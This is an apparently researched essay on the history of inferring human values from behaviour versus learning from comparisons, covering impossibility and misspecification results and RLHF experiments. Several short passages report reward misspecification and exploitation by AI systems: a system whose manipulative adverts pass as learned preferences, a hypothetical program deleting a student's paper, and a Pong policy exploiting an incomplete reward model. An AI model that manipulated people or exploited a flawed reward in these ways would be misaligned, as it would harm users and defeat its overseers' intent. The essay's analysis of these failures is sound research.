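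If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. Reading the code would show what she wants, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents what she expects. A human brain has no labels, so we would need to assume which of its processes count as beliefs and which as wants. We could also watch Alice in other games, but interpreting her play in them would take normative assumptions too.

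The choice of pair also decides what counts as manipulation. Suppose a system shows someone a manipulative advert and they buy the product. We can say either that they are still acting rationally and now want the product, or that their wants have not changed and the advert pushed them into behaviour that serves those wants badly. A system that learned wants from purchases alone could treat purchases that its adverts caused as evidence that it was giving people what they liked.

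All of this is compatible with what Evans and his co-authors concluded about Alice and Beth at the donut store. They had already made sensible normative assumptions by leaving anti-rational and indifferent planners off their list of possible agents. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair", since there are many options between assuming that people are noisily rational and assuming nothing.

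### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Anyone who accepts this has to write down some assumptions about people, and those assumptions will be partly wrong. How much do the errors matter?

Steinhardt explains in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* why more data doesn't repair a mis-specified model. Suppose we fit a straight line to points on the curve $y = x^2$. If the points are spread evenly between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, the best line has a slope of 2. If they are spread evenly between 4 and 6, it has a slope of 10. A million points in either range would give a very precise estimate, but the curve has no single true slope. A model can also go wrong when the data omit a relevant quantity. If a shop's records leave out the weather, a model of its customers may attribute their taste for cold drinks on hot days to something else that varies with temperature. Calling a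 variable in the model "utility" does not make it match what the customers want.

People's wants are always hidden from an observer, and Steinhardt and Evans list several ways to misread them. A program that observes a person repeatedly forgetting their password may infer that they enjoy resetting it. Even deciding what counts as an action involves assumptions about how the mind works. If a co-pilot hits back by reflex when someone attacks him, it is unclear whether the blow reflects his values.

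Their most worrying example concerns long-term plans. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but if small errors about how the person pursues the goal make it miss two days, it gets only 98. A program that selects models by predictive accuracy will then choose the one that is completely wrong about what the person wants. The mistake shows up only when circumstances change, for example when a shortcut to the goal appears and the chosen model still predicts more boring tasks.

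Steinhardt and Evans accept that real behaviour is richer than this. The way someone studies, for instance, reveals that they are preparing for an exam, so a model that includes the exam should predict the details better. But Steinhardt and Evans warn that a correct account of a person's plans might still add little predictive accuracy, and they draw an analogy with language modelling. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, with phrases nested inside other phrases. Yet the most successful language models of the time treated text more or less as a chain, predicting each word from the few before it, and models built around parse trees did worse or never caught on. The trees mattered only in uncommon cases, so getting them right added little to the average score. The analogy doesn't show how often the same problem would arise with real behaviour, but it does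 undermine the hope that the truest model of a person will predict best.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of Oxford later worked out mathematically exactly when a program that assumes one of the standard planners can still learn an acceptable reward function from unlimited data, even though the person follows a different planner. Their strict standard requires the learned reward function to rank all possible policies in the same order as the true one, while their looser standard requires only that the two have the same best policies.

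A program that assumes perfect rationality fails both standards if that assumption is wrong in any way. A program that assumes the softmax rule still meets the strict standard if its value of $\beta$ is wrong, but not if anything else is. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a matching result for the rule that maximises causal entropy, where only the noise setting can be wrong.

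The softmax program does better on the looser standard. It correctly identifies the best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This condition separates noise from bias. Many clumsy or distracted people would meet it, but the smoker who wants to quit would not, because he usually takes the worse action.

A wrong discount rate or a wrong idea of how actions change the world makes almost any reasonable planner fail both standards. Suppose a person is indifferent between 1 unit of reward now and a larger reward ten steps later, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. The later reward must be worth about 2.9, but an observer who assumes a factor of 0.99 will put it at about 1.1. Economists' estimates of how steeply people discount cover a fairly large range, so errors of this kind are likely.

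These results treat a learned reward function as either right or wrong, however small the mistake. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the error, using an existing distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1. A planner is continuous if small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour, as with the softmax rule. Skalse and Abate proved that with any continuous planner, an error in the observed behaviour, however small, can leave the learned reward function at a distance arbitrarily close to 1 from the true one.

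Opposite preferences can produce almost the same behaviour. If a person values one of two options 0.02 more than the other, and $\beta = 1$, they choose it 50.5% of the time. If they value it 0.02 less, they choose it 49.5% of the time. A one-percentage-point error in the model of their choices can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Requiring larger rewards doesn't prevent this in longer tasks, because large rewards and penalties can cancel out along every route and leave only a tiny difference between the routes.

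This example rules out a guarantee that covers every case, but it depends on a person who is almost indifferent, or whose choices are so noisy that they reveal very little. If someone takes the first option 95% of the time, a one-point error will not reverse the conclusion. Skalse and Abate note that their condition concerns a planner's behaviour across all reward functions at once, so a planner can fail to meet it and still support sound inferences about people with clear preferences.

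Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, when actions vary continuously, for any set of demonstrations one can invent a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward function is very far from the one the program infers. This invented person departs from the model only at the precise actions that appear in the data. Their overall view is still more hopeful, and they think it unlikely that real people would go wrong in such a targeted way.

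Their positive result needs an extra condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla attractive again. Under this condition, with $\theta^*$ for the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

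Here $D$ measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the situations the person actually encounters, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving $D$ halves the upper limit on the error in the estimate of what the person wants. Hong and colleagues take this to mean that better models of people will steadily give better estimates of what they want. Strictly, only the upper limit falls, and the error itself could rise or fall below that limit.

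In the researchers' experiments, the error in the inferred reward fell as the model of the human became more accurate. They first simulated agents on small grids that were short-sighted or overestimated their control over where they went, and the error grew gradually with the size of the bias. They then asked ten people to play *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the ten players' combined play and treated it as the true model of the human. As they shifted the program's model from near-perfect play towards this imitation, its estimate of the players' goal improved, and no small error in the model led to a terrible estimate.

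The experiment is encouraging, but only about a narrow question. The only unknown was the position of the landing pad, a single number, and everyone involved knew that the players were trying to land on it. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data single out one reward function, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Skalse and Abate object to this assumption. They also object to the measure of error, because two reward functions can be numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour. They add that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether log-concavity usually holds, and Hong and colleagues themselves describe a simple navigation task in which it fails.

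### Discouragement without a winner

The best evidence that these difficulties discouraged people comes from Evans. In the 2018 interview, he said that he and Stuhlmüller aimed to state the problem more precisely than before, and that one of their results was "realizing that this is very difficult, and understanding why it's difficult". He still expected progress on regular patterns such as time inconsistency. But Davey reports that the two had by then begun a different project, on breaking complicated reasoning into small steps that people can follow.

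These proofs cannot explain why the field as a whole first turned to deep reward models, because they came too late. Christiano and his colleagues published their work on comparisons in June 2017, six months before Armstrong and Mindermann released their proof, which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted for 2018. The mathematical results on misspecification came later still, and the work of Hong and colleagues appeared after Ouyang and colleagues had used comparisons to train a language model to follow instructions.

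In his post, Christiano described learning from behaviour as a particularly promising approach to AI safety. He advised researchers working on it to pay special attention to modelling human mistakes, as Evans and his co-authors were doing. The post therefore does not seem to have prompted the later work on comparisons, although it came early enough to do so and Christiano went on to lead that work.

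Comparisons are behaviour too, so the theorem should apply to them. Under the softmax rule, the probability that a judge picks one clip over another depends only on $\beta$ times the difference between their rewards. Reversing the signs of $\beta$ and every reward leaves that probability unchanged. No number of comparisons can therefore distinguish a judge who picks the clip they like better from one who picks the clip they like worse. Christiano and his colleagues excluded the second judge by setting $\beta$ to 1. That choice is uncontroversial, but it is a normative assumption, as was the decision by Evans and his co-authors to leave anti-rational diners off their list.

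Misspecification is just as much a problem for the simpler method. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan tested a program that applied the softmax rule to agents with various biases. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming the wrong planner did far more harm than the biases themselves. When the program had the right planner, the biases sometimes even made wants easier to infer. One agent was short-sighted and went to a nearby reward because it could not see a better one further off. The softmax program inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good. On this evidence, a researcher who worried about misspecification should have wanted a more detailed model of people.

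It may be easier to believe that a judge will answer a direct question honestly than that people's everyday behaviour reflects their values. That would give comparisons an advantage, but it would come from the kind of question people were answering, not from the impossibility result. The result can explain why someone would become less hopeful about learning human values from behaviour, but not why they would then choose a method that also fails to separate bias from preference and uses a cruder model of the person.

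## How far inference over biased planners could be scaled

Detailed models of human error may have needed too much computing power. A program can learn from a comparison using only the scores of two clips, but to learn from a person's behaviour, it has to work out what that person would have done by solving a separate planning problem for each hypothesis about their wants and failings. If the amount of computation held bias models back, better algorithms should have revived them.

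### The cost of listing every agent

For exact inference, Evans and colleagues had to cover every combination of values on their grid. Their program used dynamic programming, which stores the answers to smaller problems for reuse, but it still had to compute how each agent would plan before it could calculate the probability of the observed route.

An invented count shows how quickly the list of agents grows. Three kinds of restaurant, each with an immediate and a delayed utility, give six utilities. If each can take ten values, there are a million possible sets of wants. Now allow five discount rates, five noise levels, three agent types and a hundred settings of the agent's initial beliefs:

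$$10^6 \times 5 \times 5 \times 3 \times 100 = 7.5 \text{ billion agents}$$

Some of these are duplicates, because the discount rate makes no difference to an agent that does not discount, but 5.5 billion distinct agents remain. At a thousandth of a second per agent, one processor would take about 87 days to work through the full list, including duplicates. A fourth kind of restaurant would add two more utilities and raise this to nearly 24 years.

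Planning also takes longer for these agents than for ordinary ones. An agent that does not discount can store one value for each action in each state. For a hyperbolic discounter, that value also depends on how far ahead the agent is looking, so planning up to 20 steps ahead on a grid of 100 squares can require values for 2,000 combinations of square and delay.

Hidden facts require more computation. Suppose an agent does not know which restaurants are open, but finds out for certain when it sees one. Each restaurant is known to be open, known to be closed, or unseen. The best move depends on both this knowledge and the agent's location, so the planner has to consider every combination of the two. Three restaurants give 27 states of knowledge for each square, and ten give 59,049. If the agent's observations were unreliable, its belief that a restaurant is open could be any probability between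 0 and 1, so no finite list of states could represent every possible belief exactly.

Human biases account for much of the total number of agents, but a model without them has the same scaling problem. A plain softmax model with six utilities and five noise levels has only five million agents, and inference over them would take under an hour and a half. Adding two more kinds of restaurant would raise the number of agents to 50 billion.

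Researchers working on ordinary IRL had already found ways to avoid listing everything. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Levine and Koltun used local approximations in 2012 because repeated planning took so much computation in continuous problems with many dimensions. These approximations made possible guided cost learning, a 2016 method that uses deep networks and sampled behaviour. The same kind of approximation might have worked for biased planners, but someone would still have had to specify the biases.

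### Learning the planner with a neural network

Specifying human biases is laborious, and a program that assumes the wrong bias can be badly wrong about what a person wants. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because they underestimated the work. A program that attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the paper so that they could write it again.

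Shah and his co-authors at the University of California, Berkeley, therefore tried to learn the planner from data, using a value iteration network. Value iteration is a standard method for finding the best route through a grid. It sets each square's value to the square's own reward plus the value of the best square the agent can go to next, and repeats this until the effect of distant rewards has spread across the grid. The network's layers do a similar calculation, but training can change the details to match someone who plans badly. The program can also hold the planner fixed and adjust the rewards until the network's predictions match what the person did.

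The experiments used random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which held a reward or a penalty. Moves sometimes failed and sent the agent sideways. Each experiment had 8,000 demonstrations, each a simulated agent's complete policy for one grid. There were six basic types of agent. One planned optimally, two were hyperbolic discounters (one Naive and one Sophisticated), and one was short-sighted. Of the other two, one overestimated the chance that a move would go as intended and the other underestimated it. Adding softmax noise to each of the six produced another six.

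Since behaviour alone cannot separate a planner from a reward function, the program needed two added assumptions. One was that a demonstrator plans in the same way on every grid, which the researchers put into practice by using a single network for all of them. For the other, they tried two alternatives:

- **Known rewards:** The program knows the true rewards on 7,000 of the grids. It learns the planner from these and then infers the rewards on the remaining 1,000.
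- **Near-optimality:** The program knows no rewards but assumes that the demonstrator plans fairly well. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

The researchers scored each inferred reward function by giving it to a perfect planner and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the planner obtained. With an optimal demonstrator, inference through an exact planner scored 98.1%. The paper's text reports 86.9% for the neural network with known rewards and 86.2% for the near-optimality version. The researchers concluded that learning a person's biases helps, but that the benefit is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network.

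The paper's full results do not support such a general conclusion. A minor problem is that the 86.2% is for a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn. The researchers define their method as adjusting them together, which scored 88.5%. More importantly, the comparison uses only the optimal demonstrator, and the exact planner does much worse on some of the others. In the table below, the last column comes from the paper, and the other two are averages calculated from its figures for individual demonstrators.

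| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |
| Network, known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, near-optimality | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network that assumes softmax noise | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |

Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, the network with known rewards scored almost 18 points higher than the exact planner. The exact planner's average is low because it scored only 8.7% on the demonstrator with softmax noise and no other fault. The network built on the assumption of optimal behaviour scored 8.5% there, probably because both methods interpret random moves as deliberate. In this experiment, the network's inaccuracy lowered the score by about ten points, while a wrong assumption about noise could lower it by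 around ninety.

This does not show that learning a planner is better than writing one down, because the paper does not report results for an exact planner with a suitable amount of noise, which might have beaten every network. The original conclusion holds for demonstrators whose planning is close to what the exact planner assumes, but real people are unlikely to plan that way.

The experiment was also an easy test for methods that ignore bias. The exact planner did not model hyperbolic discounting but scored over 96% on both noise-free discounters. Shah explained in a 2020 interview with Filan that a good score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A demonstrator who eventually goes to that square reveals where it is, even if the route is poor.

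The best evidence that biases can be learned comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. The network with known rewards scored 98.5% on the Naive discounter and 98.8% on the Sophisticated one, more than 20 points above the network that assumed softmax noise. The near-optimality version scored 75.8% and 77.0%, about the same as assuming softmax noise. Its large advantage over the network that assumed optimal behaviour came almost entirely from noisy demonstrators, so it seems to have learned mainly that they were noisy. On these results, a program could learn to correct for hyperbolic discounting only if it were given the demonstrator's rewards in thousands of other cases.

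### Accurate predictions and useless rewards

Shah and colleagues also removed the near-optimality assumption by skipping the stage in which the network learns to imitate a perfect planner. The network then adjusted its planner and rewards together from a random start, guided only by the fit to the demonstrations. Its inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum on average. When it adjusted the planner and the rewards in turn, it scored −3.9%.

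The network without the assumption, which scored 2.6%, nevertheless predicted behaviour best. The researchers moved the walls of the grids, kept the rewards the same, and tested how often each method predicted the demonstrator's next action. For the optimal demonstrator, this network was right 72.4% of the time, against 63.6% for the version that started near optimality. The exact planner, whose inferred rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum, predicted only 25.7% of the actions. No method could be expected to approach 100%, because several actions are often equally good.

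The network was free to combine any planner with any rewards. It found a pair that reproduced the behaviour, but nothing in its training required the rewards to be meaningful on their own. The paper reports the same figure, 2.6% ± 3.7, for each of the twelve demonstrators. Unless this is a copying error, the inferred rewards hardly depended on the demonstrator. Shah told Filan that optimising a random reward function should give a score near zero, since the grids had similar amounts of reward and penalty.

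More computing power would not have fixed this, because the network's predictions were not the problem.

The loss of accuracy from the neural planner was easier to deal with. Part of it may have come from the size of the network, which repeated the value calculation only ten times. Shah thought this was too few to represent optimal planning exactly. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues removed the planner altogether and trained a network to go straight from examples of behaviour to the reward in any given state. It came close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. They also proved that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, the method makes the best possible inference for whatever kind of behaviour it was trained on.

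Their method works even when the demonstrations are very poor, or are gestures rather than attempts at the task. But it needs a collection of behaviour paired with the rewards that produced it, and the people it later observes must behave like those in the collection. Researchers can meet the first condition by giving people a task with a known score. This is much harder for someone's health, friendships or career, where the rewards are what we are trying to learn.

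### Sampling a few plans instead of solving every problem

Methods for avoiding exact inference existed before the field took up comparisons. In April 2017, two months before Christiano and his colleagues released their work, Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues released *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents*. They used part of a simulated drone's flight path to infer where it was heading. Most earlier methods worked out the best action in every possible state, and the researchers blamed this for scaling problems even in simple environments. Their program instead used a fast path-finding algorithm from robotics to generate routes the drone might have taken.

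Some of the drone's routes went through an unknown waypoint, which made inference slow. The researchers ran the path-finder 10,000 times and trained a neural network to recognise from each path which waypoint it had used. Given a new path, the network suggested likely waypoints, which the program then checked using Bayes' rule. This is called amortised inference, because training the network once reduces the computation needed for each later inference. A typical sample took 115 milliseconds, and the results were accurate enough for real-time use. The examples were small, and the researchers called them "quite preliminary", but in one of them the program inferred the agent's beliefs about an obstacle as well as its goal.

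Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trace learned inference back to several earlier papers, including one from 2013 by Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman. Stuhlmüller and Goodman, Evans's two co-authors, had therefore already worked on faster inference when they chose exact enumeration for their biased agents.

Three years later, *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave a larger demonstration. Its simulated agent plans only part of the way to its goal at a time. It searches a limited number of possible states, picks a promising one, carries out the plan that leads there, and then searches again. It may therefore take a wrong turn and have to come back, or use its only key on the nearest door and find that it needed the key elsewhere.

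The observer can save computation by assuming that the agent plans in this way. It starts with a set of guesses, each with a goal and a short plan. As the agent moves, the observer gives more weight to guesses that match the agent's movements and drops those that do not. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it. In the main tests, ten guesses for each possible goal were enough, and the observer never had to work out a complete solution for any goal in advance.

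Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method with Bayesian IRL, using the softmax rule and limited planning. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first, given three-quarters of the agent's route, and its average computing time per step.

| Problem | Possible states | Possible goals | Sampled plans | Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi on a grid | 125 | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s |
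| Maze with doors and keys | about $10^5$ | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | about $10^5$ | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | about $10^{30}$ | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s |

On the smallest problem, Bayesian IRL was faster and more accurate. On the maze and server problems, it did no better than guessing, because its planning calculations stopped before they converged. The sampling method could handle $10^{30}$ states because it looked at only about 13,000 of them.

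These results show that inference can be fast, but not that a better model of human error made it more accurate. The researchers also tested a version of Bayesian IRL that was given the agent's whole route in advance and could concentrate its planning there. This is impossible in real use, but it gives an idea of how the softmax rule performs when planning isn't the bottleneck. After three-quarters of the route, this version ranked the true goal first more often than the sampling method did in all four problems.

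The limited planner had a clearer advantage when an agent made mistakes. In ten maze examples, six of which involved detours or failures, its judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the softmax version that was given the route in advance. In one example, the softmax version continued to favour the wrong gem after the agent had turned back, because the softmax rule treats undoing one's last few steps as a fairly likely accident.

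Neither method fully addresses the original problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues inferred which of up to 20 goals an agent was pursuing, and their agents had no temptations or hyperbolic discounting. We can know that someone is walking towards the donut store without knowing whether they would prefer to have gone to the cafe.

A short list of goals is another limitation, since people can want almost anything. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) addresses this by generating possible goals from the scene. If someone spelling a word with blocks has put an "i" on top of an "n", the program can propose "pink" as the goal, then test it by simulating how a person with limited foresight would build that word.

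*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) is the work closest to the 2015 programme. It models drivers who notice only some of the objects on the road and plan as if the others were not there. Each driver weighs the benefit of noticing an object against the effort of keeping it in mind, but may also habitually ignore certain things. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may pay little attention to ice.

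On a small grid, Banerjee and colleagues used exact calculations to estimate three such habits for each of 1,000 simulated drivers, from 125 trips per driver. They then moved to real road scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, where exact planning was no longer practical. Instead, they trained one network to drive and hid objects from it to find out how a driver who had missed them would behave. The same network could handle every pattern of attention, so they didn't need to solve a separate planning problem for each one.

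More computation did not make every bias easy to detect. A habit of ignoring traffic cones was fairly easy to detect, but a habit of ignoring parked cars was harder. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that drivers paid attention to parked cars despite the habit, so it barely affected their behaviour. The program was also given the drivers' preferences and had to infer only their habits, and the drivers in the road scenes were simulated.

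### Handing the planning to a language model

Recent work uses language models to remove some of the remaining limits. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) notes that Bayesian methods are hard to apply to open-ended instructions because researchers have to list the goals and write rules about the effects of actions by hand. A language model can suggest goals that nobody listed, turn a written description into a planning problem, or estimate what a person would do next.

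*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model for the last of these. A robot helps a person build something without knowing what the finished object should look like. For each candidate design, the language model predicts how the person would act if that design were their goal. It then compares the predictions with what the person has done, and the comparison serves as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. This gives the robot a probability for each design without a hand-written model of how people plan.

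*AutoToM* (2025) also uses the language model to choose what to include in the model of a person, such as their beliefs or goals, before estimating the probabilities. It outperformed the alternatives in its tests on questions about mental states, but it sometimes proposed irrelevant hypotheses or estimated the probabilities of similar ones poorly. Each answer also requires several language model calls. *MindZero* (2026) avoids these repeated calls by training a model that can process images as well as text to produce likely explanations and their probabilities directly, which is again a form of amortised inference.

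These systems make inference more flexible, but most do not try to model the biases that Evans and his co-authors had in mind. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) keeps the softmax rule and acknowledges that it leaves out the systematic errors studied by Evans and by Shah. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) does allow for limited planning. From a demonstration of a physical task, it infers a short program that describes the person's intention, allowing for imperfect planning of both the order of the steps and the movements. Limited foresight is easier to include than temptation because a planning algorithm already has to stop searching somewhere.

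### The first obstacle, but not the only one

The computational explanation is strongest for the years before 2020. A researcher choosing what to work on in 2017 could see bias models running on tiny grids, while networks were being trained from comparisons to play video games. Sampling methods that could handle much larger problems were only beginning to appear. The computational explanation also fits the dates better than the impossibility theorem does, since it was obvious from the start that planning took a lot of computation.

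Comparisons also still required less computation, because the two-option rule doesn't involve simulating how a person might act, as even the fastest inverse planning does.

Computation does not seem to have been the only obstacle. Once faster methods arrived, a few researchers modelled limited planning or attention, but most kept the softmax rule rather than adding hyperbolic discounting, false beliefs and other biases to larger models. Faster inference lets researchers test more hypotheses about how people go wrong, but they still have to supply the hypotheses and some independent evidence of what people want. Shah and colleagues got that evidence by simulating demonstrators whose rewards they had chosen.

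Shah's change of mind had little to do with computing power. By the time of the interview, he mostly agreed with Filan that the softmax rule was a reasonable default, because it gives every action some probability and gives better actions more. He still thought AI systems would have to allow for human biases at some point. But he no longer expected to make an AI system safe by inferring a reward function from behaviour and optimising it perfectly, and he was not convinced that learning biases the way his paper had tried to would matter.

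## What learning from comparisons made possible

By December 2020, when Shah gave that interview, researchers had already used comparisons to train simulated robots to do backflips and language models to write summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. The reward models behind these results contained almost no account of human error. A simple explanation for the field's change of direction is that researchers followed the results. A model of bias is worth building only if bias causes problems, and on the tasks researchers took up after 2017, a one-line rule seemed to work well enough.

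Learning from comparisons predates Christiano and colleagues, who cite a line of earlier work on human ratings and rankings, including a 2012 method that used Bayesian inference to learn from pairs of short clips. But the 2012 method was tested on simulated judges who behaved exactly as its model assumed, and it described behaviour with features written by hand. Christiano and his colleagues added scale. They wanted people without expertise to be able to teach a machine a complicated task at a reasonable cost, even if nobody could demonstrate it. They also knew about the work on bias, since they thank Evans, among others, for reading drafts.

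### Training the player and the scorer together

The method trains two kinds of neural network. One is the policy, which controls a robot or a game character, and the other is the reward network, which scores what the policy does. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn higher scores from the reward network.
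2. The program cuts pairs of clips from this behaviour and shows them to a judge, who picks the better clip, calls them equally good or declines to compare them.
3. The reward network trains on all the answers so far, and the policy then learns from the updated scores.

At first the policy moves the robot at random, so the judge compares two clips of poor attempts and picks the one that looks slightly better. As the policy improves, the judge sees better attempts and the reward network can learn finer distinctions.

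The reward network gives a score to each moment of a clip, and these add up to the totals $r_1$ and $r_2$ in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which penalises the network for giving a low probability to the judge's actual answer:

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

The sum runs over all recorded pairs. If the judge picked the first clip, $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$. If the judge called the clips equally good, $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = 0.5$. The sum excludes pairs that the judge declined to compare.

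Suppose the network gives two clips total scores of 3 and 1, which means a predicted probability of 0.88 that the judge will prefer the first. If the judge prefers the first clip, the loss is only 0.13 and training barely changes the scores. If the judge prefers the second, the loss is 2.13 and training moves the two totals closer together.

Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble, usually of three reward networks. They trained each network on its own random resample of the judge's answers and used the average of the networks' scores as the reward. To choose questions, the program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed the judge those on which the networks' predictions differed most. This was a crude way to find informative questions, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

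Collecting answers throughout training was more important. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, the reward network learned only part of the true goal, and the policy exploited what was missing. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A judge still answering questions during training could have marked this play down.

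The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. When they tested both formats with simulated answers, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores in the robotics tasks, because the size of the rewards varied so much. The network also learned more from clips than from single frames. Judges needed some time to understand the situation in even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which this was no longer a problem.

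### Seven hundred answers and a backflip

Most of the judges were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They typically answered in three to five seconds, and each experiment with human judges needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Feedback had to be this sparse because reinforcement learning at this scale can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to watch all of it would be far too expensive.

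To measure success, the researchers used tasks with a known reward function and hid it from the program. With 700 human comparisons, the program nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks, although training was less stable. The researchers also tried a simulated judge that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of its answers, the program did slightly better than with the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward function rewarded behaviour that usually came before success, which made the task easier to learn.

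The results on seven Atari games, using 5,500 human comparisons for each, were more mixed. In *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, even the simulated judge's answers never produced play as good as training on the game's own score. Human answers were usually about as useful as the simulated ones or slightly worse. They worked worst on *Qbert*, where the program never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, however, training on human answers produced better play than training on the game's score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score, but the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

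The researchers also tried behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A two-legged one learned to run on one leg from 800, and a car in *Enduro* learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, as they did for two of the eight robotics tasks. On the robotics and Atari benchmarks, each result with real human feedback came from a single training run. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the method could work than that it would work reliably. Still, the backflip was impressive however many attempts it took, because it was unclear how anyone would write a reward function for it.

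Comparing the human results with those of the simulated judge, which made no mistakes, gives a rough idea of how much a better model of human error could have helped. In the robotics tasks, a human answer was worth between half a simulated answer and a whole one. In many of the Atari games, 5,500 human answers did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones, so a perfect correction for human error would have saved about 2,200 answers. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers took five hours and cost \$36 at the US minimum wage, so the saving would have been about \$16 per game.

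This estimate is crude, because contractors working at uneven speeds caused some of the gap, and the number of labels saved doesn't explain the failure on *Qbert*. But it shows why a researcher in 2017 might not have considered bias an urgent problem, because asking more questions cost very little.

### What a judge does not have to plan

Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the judge to a sports coach, who usually can't perform as well as a professional athlete but can still tell a good performance from a bad one and help the athlete improve. Similarly, a person who could never control a robot with a dozen joints can recognise a backflip.

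Comparisons have a practical advantage over IRL, which needs someone to demonstrate the task. They also change what we have to model about the person. To learn from Alice's route to the donut store, a program needs a model of how she plans. Suppose we instead show her a clip of a walk to the cafe and another of a walk to the donut store. She can say that she prefers the first without walking past any donuts, so the impatience that ruined her plan need not affect her answer.

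Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe the same advantage in terms of credit assignment, the problem of working out which past actions led to an outcome. Someone who demonstrates a game of Go has to know which moves lead to a win, while someone who judges the result can leave the reinforcement learning algorithm to find them. The argument depends on evaluation being easier than producing the right behaviour, which they believe is true of many tasks but not all. Where it is true, a machine can also become better at a task than the person who teaches it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which agents trained on human feedback outperformed their trainers.

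Learning from demonstrations had not worked well in the same video games. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) cites a 2018 test in which the leading IRL methods failed on Atari games, even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. Bias can't have been the main reason for the failure, because near-optimal players make few mistakes. This supports the explanation from success, since comparisons worked where IRL had failed for reasons that a better model of bias would not have addressed.

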